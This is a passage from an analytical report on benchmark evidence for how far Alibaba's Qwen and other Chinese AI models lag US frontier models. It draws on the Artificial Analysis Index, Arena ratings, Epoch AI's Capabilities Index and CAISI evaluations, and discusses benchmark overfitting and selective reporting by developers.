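Some users suspect that Artificial Analysis changed the Index because Chinese models were catching up. GYIBB quotes one commenter who called the timing "quite suspicious" and another who called the Index "all but useless". A third placed Qwen4-Max between Claude Sonnet and Opus 5.5 on what they considered the traditional tests for agents. These comments are second-hand and don't show how many people share the complaint.

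The timing of Artificial Analysis's v5.0 does look awkward. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on a personal weblog that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch in October. That put it ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Version 5.0 came out within days, and the same model scored 46 on it. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12.

Artificial Analysis had given its reasons in September, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, when it announced v4.3 and described the changes as an early part of a planned v5. It wanted tests closer to real work, more private questions "to prevent gaming" and fewer tests on which the top models already scored near the maximum. GDPval-AA's tasks are public, so the concern about gaming applies to it, but Artificial Analysis gave no specific reason for removing it in the v5 announcement.

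So Artificial Analysis probably didn't design v5 in response to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it can't have been responding to Qwen4-Max, which came out 20 days after v5. The choice of tests doesn't look one-sided either. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, where Qwen3.8-Max had come second in August, but kept Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every US model. The third commenter counted Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench among the traditional tests, and both are still in the Index.

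As the complaint says, v5 widened the measured gap, but it is less clear that it did so by exposing benchmark overfitting. If Chinese developers had tuned their models to public questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro should have fallen furthest behind on the private tests. Artificial Analysis instead found the widest gaps on two tests outside the private 60%: HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37% against the leader's 68%, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against 63%. The gap was slightly smaller on the private physics test, CritPt v2, at 45% against 72%.

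A simpler explanation than overfitting is that US models lead by more in science and specialist knowledge than in command-line work, and v5 gives science more weight. Some overfitting to older tests remains possible, because Terminal-Bench-Science is so new that developers had little time to tune their models to it. That argument is weaker for HLE-Diamond, which is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, an older test of expert knowledge and reasoning. These results are for Kimi, and without the same breakdown for Qwen4-Max, it is unclear whether its 43 has the same cause.

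### Votes on Arena

Qwen4-Max did better in Arena's web-development ranking, where visitors vote on pages and small apps. Its rating of 1,750 was 74 points above Qwen3.8-Max's, which by Arena's formula means visitors should prefer the new model in about 60% of direct contests. Its lead over Fable 5.1 was so small that the two should split their contests almost evenly.

The model placed fourteenth in Agent Arena, the site's ranking for models that work as agents, which fits poorly with Alibaba's claim that it is near the top in coding. This result is compatible with Arena's result for web pages, because a visitor can judge a page at a glance, while an agent can fail at any step of a long task. Coding overlaps with both kinds of work.

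The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They found that Arena let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Developers can use such data to tune their models to the voters' taste.

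Private testing can raise a rating through luck alone. If a developer submits ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. Fifteen points would be a fifth of Qwen4-Max's gain over Qwen3.8-Max, and more than enough to put Qwen4-Max above Fable 5.1.

Arena replied that any developer may test versions in advance, that it publishes a rating only for the model the developer releases, and that some of the paper's figures were wrong. Publishing only that rating is a good answer to the problem of luck if new votes keep coming in after the release, because a lucky early rating then drifts back towards the true one. It doesn't solve the problem of tuning, since a version that Alibaba or another developer picked because voters liked its style will keep its advantage however many votes Arena collects.

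The paper's main examples are Meta, Google and OpenAI, not Alibaba, and it appeared more than a year before either of these Qwen models. Qwen would be at a disadvantage under the paper's finding about data, since Alibaba has released most of its models with open weights. For Qwen4-Max, which is closed, the calculation about luck applies only if Alibaba tried more than one version on Arena before the launch.

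## How far Qwen is behind the best US models

Qwen4-Max trails the best US models on Artificial Analysis's Index. Because index points mean little to people who don't follow the index, evaluators often convert the gap into the time since a US model first reached the Chinese model's current score. Estimates published for Chinese models in 2026 range from about one month to eight. Much of that variation comes from differences in how evaluators did the conversion.

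### Turning points into months

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separated two questions that people often confuse. The backward gap is the time since the frontier was at the Chinese model's present level. The forward gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scaling01's trend lines gave a backward gap of 6.1 months. The same lines had Chinese models matching Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, about 11 months after its release. Nearly all published figures are backward gaps.

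Any such calculation needs a scale that stays the same over time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all known results, so two models can have comparable scores without taking the same tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024, Epoch AI reports, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year.

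In May 2026, Epoch AI used the backward method to compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had been no better. The average gap was 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, however, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

The scores on 23 April show where the difference comes from. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro that day, and it scored 159.4. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had 151.6. The gap of 7.8 points is 6.6 months at the trend rate, but the frontier had passed Kimi's level only 5.1 months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That model scored 153.5, which put the frontier 1.9 points above Kimi's level in one day. The frontier rose the other 5.9 points over the next 5.1 months, almost exactly the trend rate. Dividing the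 whole gap by the trend rate gives a longer lag than looking back to the release date because it also converts the 1.9 points gained in one day into months.

Epoch AI's rule for a match shortened the gap further. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it re-estimated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro under this rule, its gap on 23 April is measured from the next record, set by GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and shrinks to 4.4 months. Epoch AI says its average would have been six months if it had required a strictly higher score. Six months is the better estimate, because the 5% rule can count a model as equal when it is probably worse.

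### Qwen's gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models leaves out Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights are closed. But Epoch AI's table of ECI scores as of 1 September 2026 covers both open and closed models. Its scores and release dates can be used to calculate each Qwen model's backward gap on its release day under the strict rule.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points behind the frontier | Months behind |
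|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | February 2026 | 147.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max (preview) | April 2026 | 149.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Qwen was closest to the frontier in July 2025, fell more than eight months behind in early 2026, and then recovered much of the loss. Between the table's first and last rows, Qwen's score rose by 11.7 points and the frontier's by 15.0. The table omits Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for its score, 140.5 to 157.8, is too wide to be useful.

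The 4.9-month figure for Qwen3.8-Max is imprecise. The model scored only 0.2 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from February, and the 90% interval for its score extends about 1.9 points in each direction. If it had scored slightly below GPT-5.3 Codex, its gap would have been 5.8 months. Epoch AI's trend line reached 156.4 in mid-January, 6.4 months before Qwen3.8-Max came out. The model was therefore roughly five to six and a half months behind at its release.

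The gap soon widened again. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, during what *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes as two quiet months for Chinese models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra an ECI of 166, almost ten points above Qwen3.8-Max, or about eight months at the trend rate. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results arrive. It also changed the index's statistical model in 2026, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has 161 in the September table and 162 in Lee's article.

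As of early December, Epoch AI does not appear to have published an ECI score for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's newest flagship.

### Qwen among Chinese developers

In the September table, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, Qwen3.8-Max 156.4 and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 155.2. Their 90% intervals overlap heavily, so the three were roughly level.

Alibaba had the highest score of any Chinese developer in the table from May, when Qwen3.7-Max came out, until Kimi K3 appeared in July. The best Kimi model before K3 was Kimi K2.6, at 151.0, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2. Judging Alibaba by the best open-weight models in late May would have underestimated its progress by about two months.

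Moonshot has since moved ahead of Alibaba on the Intelligence Index, where Qwen4-Max scored three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, to measure Kimi's lag in time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368.

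Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the best US models on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Both figures are correct, because the gap grows by a day every day until Moonshot releases a better model. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's cloud from 23 October, as Willison noted at the time, when the gap was 52 days.

Raschka's article gives no figure for Qwen, and Qwen4-Max doesn't qualify for an open-weight comparison. If the Progress Index also places Qwen4-Max below Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was at least 76 days behind the best US models when Alibaba launched it on 16 November, and possibly much further. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored only 14 points lower than Kimi, but it was 175 days behind when its weights came out, because Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level in June.

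### Estimates for other Chinese models

Most estimates of the US–China gap use whichever Chinese model is best at the time, which is often not Qwen. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by seven months on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025, counting scores within one ECI point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

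CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method resembles the ECI's but uses results on individual questions. A model with capability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high, and it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

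DeepSeek's own results had suggested a much smaller gap. They put the model about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, while CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests, the science exam GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the choice of tests, and there is no sign that DeepSeek inflated its scores.

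The table sets out the main estimates. None of them is for a Qwen model.

| Source | Period | What it compared | Scale and method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and US models | ECI, looking back | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | ECI, looking back | 4 months (6 with the strict rule) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Own suite, some tests held out | About 8 months |
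| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, nearest US models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index, nearest US models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index, looking back | 93 days |

The two rows for Kimi K3 show that the estimated gap depends heavily on the index used. scaling01 dated both gaps from the nearest US models above and below Kimi K3, but the gap was more than three times as long on the ECI as on the Intelligence Index. One reason may be that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. The shorter gap may be more relevant to a company choosing a coding assistant.

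The gap also varies by field. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and US governments' testing bodies, gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That gap is far larger than Kimi K3's third place on the Intelligence Index would suggest. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6-7 months behind.

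### Why a 2.7% lead on Arena is misleading

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports what looks like the smallest gap. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%.

Claude's lead was about 40 points, which by Arena's formula means that visitors should prefer it in about 56% of direct contests. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the rating is meaningless, because the result depends on the 1,000 points that LMArena adds to every rating. Without those points, the ratings would be 503 and 463, and the same lead would be almost 9%. If LMArena added 10,000 points instead, the lead would be 0.4%.

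That lead is modest, but it measures popularity with the site's visitors and can't be converted into months without the history of US ratings. Models that are close on everyday requests can also be far apart on hard problems. For most of that March, the top Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was Kimi K2.5, which was ten points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or almost nine months at the trend rate.

The same Stanford figures show the lead growing. In February 2025, OpenAI's o1 led DeepSeek-R1 by only 0.4%, or about six points, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%.

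### Whether public tests flatter Chinese models

If Chinese developers tune their models to public tests more than US developers do, every estimate of the gap that relies on such tests is too low. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software bugs, the model scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, they were 46% and 79%.

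*How far behind are open models?* also found a larger gap on private tests, with open models roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. Epoch AI likewise warns that its four-month figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which tests to publish. Moonshot's launch results for Kimi K3 covered 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 pointed out that none of the 35 dealt with cybersecurity or long documents, and that 24 tested either vision or work as an agent.

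Public and private tests may also differ because older public tests are often too easy to separate good models. On CAISI's three maths tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so the tests could hardly have shown a large gap even if one existed. SWE-Bench Verified had more room to show a gap, which makes its contrast with PortBench more informative, but fixing a bug and translating a program are different skills. A fair comparison would need public and private questions of the same type and difficulty.

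Critics also question CAISI's independence. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It noted that the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Intelligence Index, whereas CAISI reported a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, because when CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Outsiders also can't check PortBench, since CAISI has not released it.

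On the other hand, CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results and ran DeepSeek's model with the settings the company recommends. ARC Prize, not CAISI, created the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Epoch AI's data also gives nearly the same figure as CAISI's eight months, which is the best reason to trust it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ECI at release was 149.2, a level the frontier had passed 8.5 months earlier with GPT-5. Bias at CAISI can't explain that result, and CAISI's private tests can't be the main reason for it, because Epoch AI draws on many public tests.

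DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, was an unusually weak representative of Chinese models. Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier and was only about five months behind by Epoch AI's scores. CAISI called DeepSeek's model the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which doesn't mean it was the most capable one available.

For Qwen, the question remains open. NIST's list of CAISI announcements includes evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models but none of a Qwen model. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes a small Qwen model, Qwen3-Next-80B, but only in a chart of how closely models follow Chinese government talking points. The memorised MATH-500 questions are a reason to suspect that public tests have overstated Qwen's ability, but that evidence concerns older models and a test that evaluators have mostly stopped using. Running Qwen4-Max on both SWE-Bench Verified and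 PortBench would show whether its gap with US models differs by 27 points between the two tests, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's does.
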